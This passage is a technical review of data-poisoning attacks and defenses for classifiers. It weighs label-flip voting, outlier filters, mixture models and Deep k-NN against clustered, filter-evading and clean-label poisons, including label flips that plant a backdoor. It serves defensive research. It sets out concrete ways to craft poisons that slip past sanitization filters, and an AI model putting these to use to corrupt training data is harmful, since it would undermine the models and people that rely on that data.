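Without an attack, relabeling slightly increased the error. Paudice and colleagues attribute this to relabeling some genuine examples incorrectly, mostly where the classes overlap. They expect these mistakes to affect both classes about equally and so do little harm to the classifier. This assumption is less safe when one class is much smaller or contains a rare subgroup. Suppose five genuine examples of a rare kind are surrounded by examples of the other class, and $k=10$. Each of the five has only four neighbors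 of its own kind and six from the other class, so with $\eta$ at 0.6 or below, all five get the wrong label.

### When the flips are neighbors

The calculations above assume that flips are scattered, and Paudice and colleagues left coordinated poisons to future work. A vote fails once flipped labels are the local majority, and the shift from success to failure can be abrupt. In an isolated cluster of 11 class A examples, with $k=10$ and $\eta=0.6$, each example's neighbors are the other ten.

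| Labels flipped to B | Neighbors of a flipped example | Neighbors of a clean example | Wrong labels after relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 A, 4 B | 5 A, 5 B | 0 |
| 6 | 5 A, 5 B | 4 A, 6 B | 11 |

Flipping five labels has no effect. If the attacker flips a sixth, the defense changes the remaining five labels from A to B, so the attacker gets 11 wrong labels by flipping six. A defender who deletes flagged examples instead of relabeling them would remove the five clean ones and keep all six poisoned ones.

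Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, prove how many poisons a nearest-neighbor vote can withstand. If the leading label has $s_a$ votes and the runner-up $s_b$, the winner cannot change as long as the number of poisons is at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{s_a - s_b}{2} \right\rceil - 1,$$

plus, in some cases, one more that depends on how the vote breaks ties. They prove this for the classification of new inputs, but the counting is the same when training examples vote on one another. A unanimous vote of ten withstands four poisons. The size of the dataset does not appear in the formula, so an attacker who can place a handful of flips next to one another can win a local vote even in a dataset of millions. A larger $k$ raises the price, but it also lets the surrounding class outvote larger groups of genuine examples.

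*Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (Ihara Centurion, Chubarian and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm for the attacker. It looks for the $m$ label flips that make a nearest-neighbor vote mislabel as many points as possible, which is essentially the best attack on relabeling with $\eta=0.5$. The algorithm randomly cuts the data into small groups that keep most points together with their neighbors, tries every combination of flips within each group, and then divides the budget of $m$ flips among the groups. With $n$ points, the number it mislabels is within $\varepsilon n$ of the optimum. Its running time is doubly exponential in the number of dimensions, so it is infeasible on data with 54 features or 784 pixels.

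A real attacker can use a cruder method. Tavallali, Behzadan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Poisoning Attacks and Defense for General Multi-Class Models*, divide the training data into clusters, each with a center and a label. To change a cluster's label, they relabel half of its members plus one with the label that is rarest in it. They start with the clusters that need the fewest flips and continue until they have used all the flips allowed. The attack therefore targets the smallest clusters, which may correspond to minority groups in the data. They prove that, if the centers stay fixed, the attack can add at most about two training errors per flip. The 11-point cluster comes close to that limit.

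They compared the cluster attack with random flips and with flips near the decision boundary, on datasets including MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. They trained several kinds of model on the poisoned data, such as decision trees, support vector machines and nearest-neighbor classifiers, and scored each attack by the lowest error among these models. By that measure, the cluster attack did the most damage, or about as much as the next best attack.

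Tavallali and colleagues did not test Paudice and colleagues' vote against these flips, and the result would depend on what surrounds each cluster. If $k$ is much larger than the cluster and the nearest points outside it belong to its true class, the vote can still correct the flipped labels. If the cluster is isolated and has more than $k$ members, as in the example, the vote fails.

Their own defense also uses nearest neighbors, but it judges whole clusters using trusted data. It fits a set of labeled centers to the training data, gives each center a radius, and ignores examples outside that radius as suspicious. It then removes a center and its examples if their labels are very mixed and removing them lowers the error on a clean validation set. In the experiments, this set was 8% the size of the training set.

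Some outside information of this kind is necessary. If an attacker marks most emails in an isolated cluster of spam as legitimate, the result looks exactly like a cluster of legitimate email in which someone has marked a few as spam by mistake, so a vote among the training labels cannot distinguish the two cases.

The defense had a lower test error than the other models in most of the experiments. Tavallali and colleagues claim in their introduction that it detects up to 80% of the flipped examples, but in their results section they report up to 70%, with a "true positive" ratio of 50–60%. If that ratio is the share of flagged examples that were flipped, 40–50% of the examples the defense removed were clean.

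### An independent comparison

In *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021) compared the neighbor vote with two per-class outlier detectors and a new method. They ran the vote with $k=10$ and a threshold of 0.6, and deleted the examples it flagged instead of relabeling them. Their own method trains a small neural network on the poisoned data, removes the examples whose given label the network assigns a very low probability, then retrains and repeats.

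The test was harder than plain label flipping. Their own method's figures match those they report elsewhere for back-gradient poisons, so the comparison almost certainly used that attack. The attacker flips the labels and also optimizes the inputs, using a gradient computed by tracing the training steps backwards. Poisons made up 10% of each dataset.

Müller and colleagues report false positives and false negatives as shares of the whole dataset, which makes the errors look small. Even flagging examples at random gives only 0.09 for each. On average, the vote missed 18% of the poisons (reported as 0.018) and flagged 3.4% of the clean examples (reported as 0.031). The table instead gives all results as shares of the poisons or of the clean examples.

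| Dataset | Features | Clean examples flagged by the vote | Poisons missed: vote | Poisons missed: k-th neighbor distance | Poisons missed: LOF | Poisons missed: Müller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in the plane | 2 | 2.2% | 13% | 11% | 13% | 34% |
| BreastCancer | 30 | 3.8% | 11% | 85% | 50% | 34% |
| Spambase | 57 | 10.9% | 51% | 97% | 75% | 55% |
| MNIST, two digits | 784 | 2.8% | 20% | 32% | 34% | 13% |
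| MNIST, three digits | 784 | 2.1% | 23% | 12% | 16% | 8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, two classes | 784 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, three classes | 784 | 1.9% | 9% | 14% | 32% | 8% |
| Mean | | 3.4% | 18% | 36% | 31% | 22% |

On average, the vote missed fewer poisons than any other method, including the one Müller and colleagues propose, so their claim to improve both kinds of error by at least 50% does not hold against the vote. Their method did flag only about half as many clean examples (1.8%) as the vote did. The samples were small. Most training sets had 100 to 300 genuine examples, so each run contained roughly 11 to 33 poisons, and the figures are averages over five runs.

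Müller and colleagues' results do not support their claim that the vote and the outlier detectors suffer from the curse of dimensionality because they depend on distances. The vote made no errors on one of the 784-pixel problems and did worst on Spambase, which has 57 features. Their own method, which uses no distances between examples, also did worst on Spambase.

Class overlap better explains the vote's results. A network trained on clean data reached 100% accuracy on the two Fashion-MNIST classes and 88% on Spambase, the highest and lowest of the seven datasets. When clean examples of the two classes are hard to separate, many have neighbors with the other label.

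The k-th neighbor distance failed in a different way, missing 85% of the poisons on BreastCancer and 97% on Spambase, where it had worked almost perfectly against poisons aimed at a linear classifier. The poisons here targeted a neural network, which may have kept them closer to the genuine data. The features' units may also matter. Spambase's 57 features include counts of capital letters that can reach the thousands and word frequencies that are mostly close to zero. Without rescaling, the capital letter counts would determine nearly the whole distance. BreastCancer mixes units similarly, while all pixels share one scale.

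### Flips that plant a backdoor

Besides lowering a classifier's accuracy, label flips can plant a backdoor. An attack called FLIP does this without changing any training images. The attacker trains models on images that carry the backdoor's trigger, then looks for label changes on the clean images that make training follow the same path. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. After 1,500 flips, or 3% of the labels, the trained network classified 99.7% of trucks with the trigger as deer.

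These flips are concentrated in particular classes. In the dog-to-cat attack, 1,416 of the 1,500 flipped images showed dogs and 1,499 of the new labels were "cat". Dey and Islam found each image's nearest neighbors using embeddings from a pretrained network, then scored the image by the share of those neighbors with a different label. They deleted the 5–6% of images with the highest scores and retrained the classifier.

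| Attack | Success without defense | Success after the vote | Same error in a model trained on clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 99.7% | 8.6% | 0.1% |
| Dog to cat | 94.7% | 53.6% | 6.1% |

The vote's AUROC for dogs and cats was 0.967, yet the flips it left behind kept the backdoor working more than half of the time. Paudice and colleagues could tolerate surviving flips near the boundary because those hardly affect overall accuracy, but that reasoning does not hold for a backdoor.

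Dey and Islam also counted how many flips the vote cannot detect. For each pair of classes, they took every image of the first class and checked whether at least half of its neighbors already had the label of the second. No truck met this test for deer, but 265 dogs met it for cat. The count requires clean labels and an encoder but no attack, so someone with a clean sample could estimate in advance which classes are vulnerable. The count is probably too low if an attacker coordinates the flips, because it assumes clean neighbors, and each dog relabeled as a cat adds a vote for "cat" in the neighborhoods around it.

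## Poisons placed to pass the filter on Enron and IMDB

The optimized poisons in the Spambase and MNIST experiments were easy to catch because the attacker ignored the filter. Paudice and colleagues asked for tests with an attacker who takes the filter into account. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018; journal version 2022) reported such tests within the year. With 3% poisoned data and the filters running, its attacks raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%.

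### The defender's setup

The two tasks are to separate spam from legitimate email in the Enron corpus and positive from negative film reviews on IMDB. The classifier is a linear support vector machine, and each feature is the number of times one word occurs. The Enron training set has about 4,100 emails and a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and the IMDB set has 25,000 reviews and a vocabulary of 90,000 words. A poison level of 3% means roughly 120 emails or 750 reviews. Each poison must be a list of non-negative whole-number word counts, but it doesn't have to be readable as text.

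The defender has no trusted data, so he fits a filter to the whole training set, including the poisons, deletes the examples with the highest scores and trains on the rest. The five filters score examples using the distance to the fifth nearest neighbor, a singular value decomposition, the distance from the class mean, the position along the line between the two class means, and the training loss.

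The singular-value filter assumes that genuine examples lie close to a subspace of low dimension. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the training examples, and let the columns of $V_r$ be the $r$ directions that account for most of it (its top right singular vectors). The outlier score is the length of whatever part of an example lies outside the subspace those directions span:

$$q_{SVD}(x) = \lVert x - V_r V_r^\top x \rVert$$

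Suppose that genuine emails always contain "meeting" and "agenda" equally often, so that a single direction describes both counts. An email that contains each word three times scores 0. An email that contains "meeting" six times and "agenda" zero times has the same total, but it scores about 4.2, which is its distance from the nearest point with equal counts (three of each).

### How poisons shape the filter

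A filter fitted to poisoned data measures how unusual an example is relative to a set that includes the attacker's examples. If the filter scores each example by its distance to its fifth-nearest neighbor, six identical poisons all score zero and look more normal than any genuine email without copies. The attacker in the Enron experiment could add enough poisons to make 20 such groups.

A larger $k$ only increases the number of poisons the attacker must group together. If all 120 poisons are at the same point, their scores stay at zero until $k$ reaches 120. At that $k$, the filter also scores a genuine group of forty near-identical invoices by their distance to unrelated mail, and may delete them.

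The singular-value filter can fail for the same reason. A direction is included in the subspace if the squared lengths of the examples along it have a large enough total. Suppose the weakest direction in the subspace has a total of 1,000, and a poison of length 10 points in a direction no genuine email uses. One copy contributes only 100, so its direction stays outside the subspace and the poison scores 10, the highest possible score for an example of its length. Eleven copies contribute 1,100, so their direction replaces the weakest genuine one. All eleven then score zero, while genuine emails that depended on the replaced direction score higher than before.

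A filter on training loss has this problem too, since a classifier trained on the poisons has already adjusted to them. Deleting more examples doesn't necessarily help. If 3% of the training data is poisoned, removing the highest-scoring 5% could remove all the poisons, but when the poisons have the lowest scores, it deletes only genuine examples.

### Room inside the accepted region

Crowding explains how poisons can look normal to some filters, but not how they can still be harmful, since Paudice and colleagues' optimized poisons did their damage by moving far from the data. In high dimensions, an example can move a long way without getting an unusually high anomaly score.

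If each of a class's $d$ coordinates follows a standard normal distribution, a genuine example's squared distance from the class mean is the sum of $d$ squares that each average 1, so its distance is about $\sqrt{d}$. Nearly all of that distance comes from small deviations in every direction. Along any one direction chosen in advance, a typical example is about 1 unit from the mean. A filter that allows distances of $\sqrt{d}$ must also accept a poison that lies that far from the mean along a single direction.

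| Dimensions | Distance of a typical genuine example | Standard deviations available in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 784 | 28 | 28 |
| 5,000 | 71 | 71 |

In the earlier one-dimensional example, six poisons about 20 standard deviations away outweighed 50 genuine points. Any sensible filter would delete those poisons, but in 5,000 dimensions a filter on the distance from the mean would accept poisons more than three times as far out.

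Nearest-neighbor distance does little better on such data. Two genuine examples are about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart. A poison at distance $\sqrt{d}$ from the mean, in a direction unrelated to a given genuine example, is also about $\sqrt{2d}$ from that example, because the squared lengths add. The singular-value filter has a different weakness. It measures only the part of an example outside the subspace, so a poison within the subspace scores zero whatever its length, and the defender needs another filter to limit that length.

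The table overstates how much room an attacker has in real email, because word counts don't vary independently and equally in every direction. If genuine examples varied in only 15 directions, an attacker could move a poison just under 4 standard deviations along one of them, and a step in any other direction would be easy to detect. But a vocabulary of thousands of words, most absent from most emails, still gives the attacker more choices than the 54 yes-or-no features of Spambase.

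### What the attacks achieved

Koh and colleagues wrote the filters into the attacker's optimization problem as constraints. The attacker looks for the most damaging poisons that pass the filters and places them near one another. An exact solution would require retraining the classifier for every candidate, so they developed three approximations, based on influence functions (estimates of how the model would change if one training example changed), minimax duality, and the conditions that a trained model's parameters must satisfy at the optimum.

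| | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB reviews | 12% | 29% |

The attacks evaded filters based on nearest neighbors, singular values and training loss. Earlier attacks that did not account for the filters mostly failed against them. On Enron, the influence-function attack on its own raised the error above 20%.

Koh and colleagues' attack, designed to pass the filter, raised test error on Enron by 21 percentage points. Paudice and colleagues' attack on Spambase raised it by about 8 points with no filter in place and more than six times as much poison. The datasets and classifiers differ, so the ratio between the two increases means little, but the Enron result shows that damaging poisons are not always easy to detect. The earlier evidence that they were came from attackers who had no reason to hide.

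The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data, the learning algorithm and the filters. Hardly any real attacker knows all of this. Li, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers*, make this objection to an earlier attack by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, which also used duality. They consider that attack of limited practical use because it needs the full clean training set and cannot handle the non-convex losses of neural networks.

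The objection applies more to the size of the damage than to the evasion. An attacker needs detailed knowledge to find the 120 emails that hurt a particular classifier most, but only has to guess that $k$ is small to make a group of poisons score zero under a fifth-neighbor filter. The 24% is best read as a worst case for these filters, which a defender who wants a guarantee has to plan for.

### Scoring against trusted data only

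Koh and colleagues discuss using trusted data and removing duplicates as possible defenses, but they test neither. Their effects can be partly worked out from the scores.

Copies of a poison do not lower one another's nearest-neighbor scores when the reference set contains only trusted examples. Adding copies also does not change the singular-value filter's subspace when it is fitted to trusted emails, so the poisons in the example score 10 again. Trusted data therefore removes the attacker's influence on the filter, as long as the trusted examples are clean.

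Trusted data does not stop an attacker from placing poisons inside the accepted region. The $\sqrt{2d}$ calculation uses only the distance from a poison to genuine examples, so it holds even if all of those examples are trusted. Paudice and colleagues' good results with trusted data are consistent with this, because the poisons they caught were made without regard to any threshold and ended up at the edge of the legal range.

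A small trusted set also makes some filters worse. The subspace spanned by 200 trusted emails has at most 200 dimensions out of 5,000. Any word that does not occur in those emails lies entirely outside the subspace, so a genuine email about a new subject gets a high score. The defender can raise the threshold to keep such emails, but then poisons with higher scores also pass the filter.

### Removing duplicates

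A defender without trusted data could delete repeated examples before computing any score. This stops poisons that are exact copies, but an attacker can evade it by varying each poison slightly. If six poisons are identical except that each contains a different extra word, any two of them are $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.4) apart. Two genuine emails whose counts differ by one on 50 words are about 7.1 apart. The poisons no longer score zero, but they still look far more normal than the genuine emails.

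The defender can go further and keep only one example from each group within some distance $R$. To remove the whole advantage of crowding, $R$ must be about as large as the typical fifth-neighbor distance among genuine examples. But about half of the genuine examples then have at least five neighbors within $R$, and the rule deletes many of them. It affects spam the most, because senders post the same message thousands of times with small changes, and deleting these near-copies removes evidence about the most common kinds of spam.

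Duplicate removal therefore only partly limits the attacker's influence on the filter and, like trusted data, does not shrink the region the filter accepts. Removing exact copies takes so little effort that there is little reason to skip it, but a defender should not expect it to stop an attacker who knows about it.

### Giving a cluster a component of its own

Because poisons may form a cluster, another approach is to judge each cluster as a whole. Li and colleagues do this without any trusted data. They model each class as a mixture of components. Each component is a probability distribution that covers one group of similar examples, and it is a distribution over words for text and a Gaussian for images. They hope the poisons will concentrate in a few components.

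The method uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard measure for choosing between models of different size:

$$\text{BIC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|\theta| \log T - L$$

Here $|\theta|$ is the number of parameters in the mixtures, $T$ the number of training examples and $L$ the log-likelihood, which is high when the mixtures fit the data well. A lower BIC is better, so a component is worth keeping only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty for its parameters.

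Once the mixtures are fitted, the defender can keep, revise or remove each component. Revising a component means moving out the examples that a component of another class fits better, then refitting it to the rest. Removing a component means reassigning each of its examples to whichever other component fits it best. The defender makes the single change that lowers BIC most and repeats the process until no change lowers it further. The defender then deletes every example whose assigned class differs from its label.

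Suppose $T$ is 20,000, so each parameter adds about 5 to BIC. A spam component with 200 parameters contains 50 mislabeled legitimate emails and 10 genuine spam emails. Each of the 50 gains 12 in log-likelihood by moving to a component of legitimate mail, so revising the spam component lowers BIC by 600. Removing it lowers BIC by a further 990 because its parameters are gone, but the 10 genuine spam emails must move to a spam component that fits each of them worse by 30, which raises BIC by 300. Removal therefore lowers BIC by 1,290 in total, and the defender chooses it. With 100 genuine spam emails instead of 10, moving them would raise BIC by 3,000, and the defender would revise the component. The defender deletes the same 50 emails in both cases.

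Li and colleagues tested the method on two text datasets and three image datasets. Their poisons are genuine examples with wrong labels, often added in large numbers. The table shows test errors under the strongest attack on each dataset. For the email data, the strongest attack is the one that damaged the classifier most. The label vote uses ten neighbors.

| Dataset | Genuine examples | Poisons | Error without poison | No defense | Label vote | Mixture model |
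|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2005 email | 17,486 | 6,000 | 4.8% | 28.9% | 16.3% | 12.7% |
| 20 Newsgroups, five classes | about 3,000 | 800 | 8.3% | 47.2% | 26.1% | 12.6% |
| MNIST, five digits | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3.8% | 42.9% | 4.6% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10, five classes | 20,000 | 4,000 | about 14% | 25.7% | 32.5% | 15.8% |
| STL-10, five classes | 2,500 | 500 | 9.7% | 18.4% | 29.4% | 11.0% |

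The first three rows are for a linear support vector machine and the last two for deep networks. The mixture model recovers most of the lost accuracy in every row, and the label vote does better only on MNIST. On the email data, the mixture model's advantage over the vote is largest when the attacker poisons one class heavily. With 6,000 legitimate emails labeled as spam, the vote caught 58% of the poisons and left an error of 22.5%, while the mixture model caught 89% and left an error of 6.7%. The vote fails because this many wrong labels often form a local majority, but the mixture model can still compare a whole group with the mail in the other class.

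The method also deletes clean examples. On CIFAR-10, under the strongest attack, it flagged 93% of the poisons (about 3,720) and 16.3% of the clean images (about 3,250). These figures come from Li and colleagues, and contradict their statement that the method flags almost no clean examples on 20 Newsgroups, CIFAR-10 and STL-10.

The choice of representation may explain this. For CIFAR-10 and STL-10, Li and colleagues fitted the mixtures to features from the attacked classifier's second-to-last layer. A defender without clean data must train that classifier on the poisoned set, so the attacker can influence the features as well as the filter. The false positive rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 2.7% without an attack to 16.3% under the strongest one. On STL-10, where the network was pretrained on other images, the rate never exceeded 0.3%. Pretraining may have limited the poisons' effect on the features,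 though the two datasets also differ in other ways.

The assumption that poisons collect in their own components mostly failed on the email data. Li and colleagues report that most of the poisoned components also contained clean emails, and they attribute this to the 30,000 word features, which make the groups hard to separate. The method handled this by revising those components more often than it removed them.

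None of these experiments uses poisons of the kind Koh and colleagues designed. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know about the defense, and a mislabeled genuine email is easy for the defense to catch because, by construction, it fits some other class well. A poison made to pass a filter need not resemble genuine examples of any class.

The criterion can even protect a tight cluster of poisons. In Li and colleagues' model of MNIST, each component has 1,568 parameters, a mean and a variance for each pixel. With 10,000 training examples, removing a component lowers the criterion's penalty by about 7,200. Suppose a component of poisons has the same mean as its nearest rival but half the standard deviation in every pixel. Moving the poisons to the rival lowers the log-likelihood by about 250 per poison, so 29 poisons are enough for the criterion to keep the component. The component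 fits its own examples better than any other does, so the method flags none of them. Mixture modeling therefore counters clustered poisons only if another class fits the cluster better, and it doesn't shrink the accepted region.

The fitted mixtures might still help a defender who reads a sample of emails from each component. On the email data, each class had at most 49 components, so reading ten emails per component would mean fewer than 1,000 in total. A person should easily recognize a cluster of meaningless word lists labeled as spam, even when every score is low.

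Some filters, such as Sever (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019), flag examples that agree with one another. Sever, which Li and colleagues include in their comparison, computes how each example would change the model's parameters, finds the direction in which these changes are strongest, and gives high scores to the examples that contribute most to it. The singular-value filter on Enron does nearly the opposite, giving lower scores to examples that join a dominant direction. In principle, a group of poisons that all push the classifier the same way should become easier for Sever to detect as the group grows.

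Sever's results on mislabeled examples were uneven, even though Li and colleagues supplied the true share of poisons. Under the strongest attack, it detected 88% of the poisons with a linear classifier on MNIST, but only 49% on 20 Newsgroups and 37% with a deep network on CIFAR-10. It also has to repeat the decomposition and retrain the classifier several times, which took 1,122 seconds with a deep network on MNIST, compared with 427 for the mixture model and 2 for the label vote.

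Harmful poisons also do not always form a cluster. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) found that in clean-label attacks on single images, the gradients of the effective poisons move away from those of their class and from one another early in training. The paper's defense therefore drops isolated examples, whereas a defense against tightly clustered poisons would drop the cluster.

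## Deep k-NN against clean-label poisons on CIFAR-10

The best-known clean-label attacks on single images place the poisons' embeddings at or around the embedding of the image the attacker wants misclassified. In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) used this to filter out poisons. They removed a training image if its label differed from the most common label among its nearest neighbors, which they found by comparing embeddings instead of pixels. In two experiments on CIFAR-10, the filter removed 1,309 of 1,310 poisons, using an encoder trained only on clean images.

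### What the attacker moves

In the usual example, the attacker wants a classifier to label a particular photograph of a frog as a ship. He slightly alters a few photographs of ships but keeps their labels. The frog photograph is the target, frogs are the target class and ships are the base class.

Feature collision moves the embedding of each altered ship image onto that of the target frog. This works well when the attacker knows the victim's encoder. If the attacker has to craft the poisons on a substitute encoder, their embeddings are away from the target's in the victim's feature space, and the classifier can often still separate them from the frog.

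The convex polytope attack therefore surrounds the target with several poisons. A linear classifier labels an embedding $z$ as a ship when $w^\top z + b > 0$. Suppose the target's embedding $z_t$ is a weighted average of the poison embeddings $z_1, \dots, z_n$, with nonnegative weights $c_j$ that sum to 1. Then

$$w^\top z_t + b = \sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j \,(w^\top z_j + b)$$

If the classifier labels every poison as a ship, the right-hand side is positive, so the classifier labels the frog as a ship too. The poisons need not be very close to the target. For example, poisons at (2, 0), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2) in the plane are each about 2 units from a target at the origin, but any straight line that has all three poisons on one side also has the target on that side.

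In pixel space, poisoning an image hardly changes its distances to other images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If two unrelated images differ by about 0.3 per value, on a scale from 0 to 1, they are 16.6 apart. Changing every value by 0.1, a common limit in these experiments, moves an image by 5.5. If that change is unrelated to the differences between images, the squared lengths add, and the poison ends up 17.5 from the others, 5% farther than before. Since all its distances grow by about the same amount, the poison keeps roughly the same neighbors, and a vote among them gives the same result.

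In feature space, the same small change carries the image from the ships to the frogs, where a label vote can detect it.

### The vote and the choice of k

Deep k-NN is essentially Wilson's editing rule applied in feature space. The defender embeds each image using the output of the encoder's second-to-last layer, then deletes every image whose label is less common among its k nearest neighbors than some other label. An image stays if its label ties for most common.

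Poisons near the same target can vote for one another, so Peri and colleagues argue that $k$ should be greater than $2n$, where $n$ is the number of poisons. With five poisons and $k=8$, a poison's neighbors may be the other four poisons and four frogs, and deep k-NN keeps the poison because the vote is tied. With $k=11$, the other poisons have four votes and the frogs have seven. Since a poison does not vote on itself, $k = 2n-1$ would be enough.

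The argument assumes that the seven remaining neighbors all belong to one class. If they were three frogs, two birds and two deer, "ship" would win with four votes. Peri and colleagues report that this did not happen in practice, because a good encoder separates the classes well and a poison's neighborhood usually contains only examples from the base and target classes.

### Two experiments

To test the defense against feature collision, the researchers made 16 collections of 50 poisons each. They trained a modified AlexNet, an early image network, on clean data. They then used deep k-NN with $k=5{,}000$ to filter the clean data plus one collection of poisons, and fine-tuned the network on what was left.

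The convex polytope experiments used eight kinds of network, each pretrained on 48,000 clean images and then fine-tuned on 500 others, 50 per class. There were 102 sets of five poisons, and each set replaced five of the 50 ship images. The attacker crafted the poisons on substitute networks without knowing the victim's parameters. The filter used $k=50$ in these experiments.

In both cases Peri and colleagues counted only collections that had succeeded against an undefended model.

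| Filter | Feature collision: poisons removed | Clean images removed | Convex polytope: poisons removed | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Distance to class centroid | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |
| One-class SVM | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% |
| Random removal | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 47 of 510 | 10.0% |

After Deep k-NN, every attack failed. The centroid filter stopped only half of the feature collision attacks.

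That filter removes a fixed share of each class, and its good result against convex polytopes is partly due to the share chosen. A quota of five images per class accounts for the 9.1%, since the five ships removed are all poisons and the other nine classes lose 45 of the 495 clean images. The quota therefore matched the number of poisons exactly, a match that Deep k-NN did not depend on. Against feature collision, a quota of 1% allowed about 50 deletions in the poisoned class, which again equalled the number of poisons, but half of the images removed were clean.

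The two false positive rates for Deep k-NN differ by a factor of seven, probably more because of whether the network had already trained on the clean images than because of the attack. In the feature collision experiment, AlexNet had already learned the labels of the clean images being filtered. In the other experiment, the 500 images were new to the encoder. An encoder always places some new images among those of the wrong class, and the 4.3% false positive rate is not far from the networks' test error of about 6%. That rate is the better guide for a defender filtering new data.

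Peri and colleagues also tried pretraining the encoder to resist small changes to its input, without a filter. This stopped 98.6% of the convex polytope attacks, but test accuracy fell to 85.2%, compared with 93.9% after Deep k-NN.

### How large k should be

A defender does not know how many poisons there are, so Peri and colleagues relate $k$ to the size of the largest class. With 50 images per class and five poisons, protection was close to its maximum at $k=10$ and became complete for all eight networks once $k$ exceeded 50. Test accuracy fell slightly when $k$ was more than twice the class size and sharply when it was more than four times the class size. Peri and colleagues recommend a $k$ between one and two times the class size, which gave the best balance between catching poisons and keeping clean images.

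The filter fails when $k$ is very large. In a balanced set of ten classes with 50 images each, every image has 49 others from its own class and 50 from each other class. If $k$ covers the whole set, every image loses the vote 49 to 50 and the filter deletes everything.

Deep k-NN can also fail when the target class is rare. Suppose the set contains only 20 frogs and $k=100$. Even if all 20 frogs are among a poisoned ship's neighbors, the other 80 are four poisons, also labeled as ships, and 76 other images. If 16 of those 76 are genuine ships, the vote is tied at 20 and the poison stays. In the experiments with $k=100$, protection weakened when the target class had less than 70% as many images as the other classes.

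The fix is to copy the images of each rare class until all classes are the same size before running the filter. This made protection nearly perfect at every degree of imbalance and raised test accuracy by up to 8% when the target class was very small.

Copying helps because it gives the target class more votes, but it would also give more votes to poisons in a rare base class. If five of the ten images in a class are poisons and the other classes have 50 images each, copying turns the five poisons into 25, and the rule $k > 2n$ then requires a $k$ above 50 instead of above 10. Peri and colleagues varied only the size of the target class, although the attacker can choose a rare base class.

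### Bullseye Polytope

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, improved the convex polytope attack. The older attack is satisfied as soon as the target lies anywhere inside the shape that the poisons form. In the triangle above, that could be (1.9, 0), right beside a corner, and a slightly different encoder would put the target outside. Bullseye Polytope gives all $n$ poisons equal weight, which pulls the target toward the center. Over a set of $m$ substitute encoders $\phi_i$, it minimizes

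$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\bigl\lVert \phi_i(x_t) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\phi_i(x_j)\bigr\rVert^2}{\lVert\phi_i(x_t)\rVert^2}$$

where $x_t$ is the target and $x_j$ the $j$-th poison, within the usual limit on pixel changes. With fixed weights there is less to optimize. Crafting five poisons took 47 minutes instead of nearly 17 hours.

They ran both attacks against Deep k-NN on the same kind of 500-image fine-tuning set. The figures below are averages over 50 targets and eight networks.

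| k | 5 Bullseye poisons: removed | Attack success | 10 Bullseye poisons: removed | Attack success | 10 convex polytope poisons: removed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 42.5% | 0 | 57.8% | 0 | 51.3% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 20.5% | 4.3 | 49.3% | 7.6 | 14.0% |
| 8 | 4.8 | 1.3% | 5.7 | 31.3% | 9.0 | 3.3% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0% | 6.5 | 26.5% | 9.3 | 2.3% |
| 18 | 5.0 | 0% | 9.5 | 3.0% | 9.6 | 0% |
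| 22 | 5.0 | 0% | 9.9 | 0.3% | 9.6 | 0% |

The results agree closely with the counting argument. Five poisons could tie at $k=8$ but not at $k=10$, and ten could tie at $k=18$ but not at $k=22$. Bullseye poisons survive filtering at small $k$ more often than the older ones, apparently because they lie closer together. At $k=1$, the filter keeps a poison only if its nearest neighbor is labeled "ship". More than half of the ten Bullseye poisons met this condition, compared with only a quarter of the ten older ones.

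In general, Bullseye Polytope evades Deep k-NN when $k$ is too small for the number of poisons, and the filter stops it when $k$ is about twice that number and enough genuine images of the target class are nearby. *PIFC-CLD* (Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues) describes the attack as able to evade Deep k-NN, which is true only when $k$ is too small. The paper's own forensic method starts from an image that the trained model has already misclassified and searches for the poisons closest to it, so it cannot clean a dataset before training.

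Aghakhani and colleagues also criticize the filter's precision. With $k=22$, it deleted about 27 images to catch five poisons and 31 to catch ten. About 21 of the deleted images were clean in both cases, so the low precision mostly reflects how few poisons there were. Twenty-one clean images out of 500 is a modest loss, but a defender who inspects the flagged images will find that most are harmless.

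Raising $k$ does not help when the poisons outnumber the target class. If there are 60 poisons and 50 frog images, each poison can have 59 other poisons nearby, and the frog images cannot outnumber them however large $k$ is. Aghakhani and colleagues found that most poisons passed the filter in such cases.

The other case is when the target belongs to none of the classes in the training set. The targets were photographs of flowers, and no single genuine class had enough images near the poisons to outvote them. At $k=50$ the attack still succeeded 66% of the time. Stopping it required a $k$ above 150, which is three times the class size and well outside the recommended range, and removed 45 clean images.

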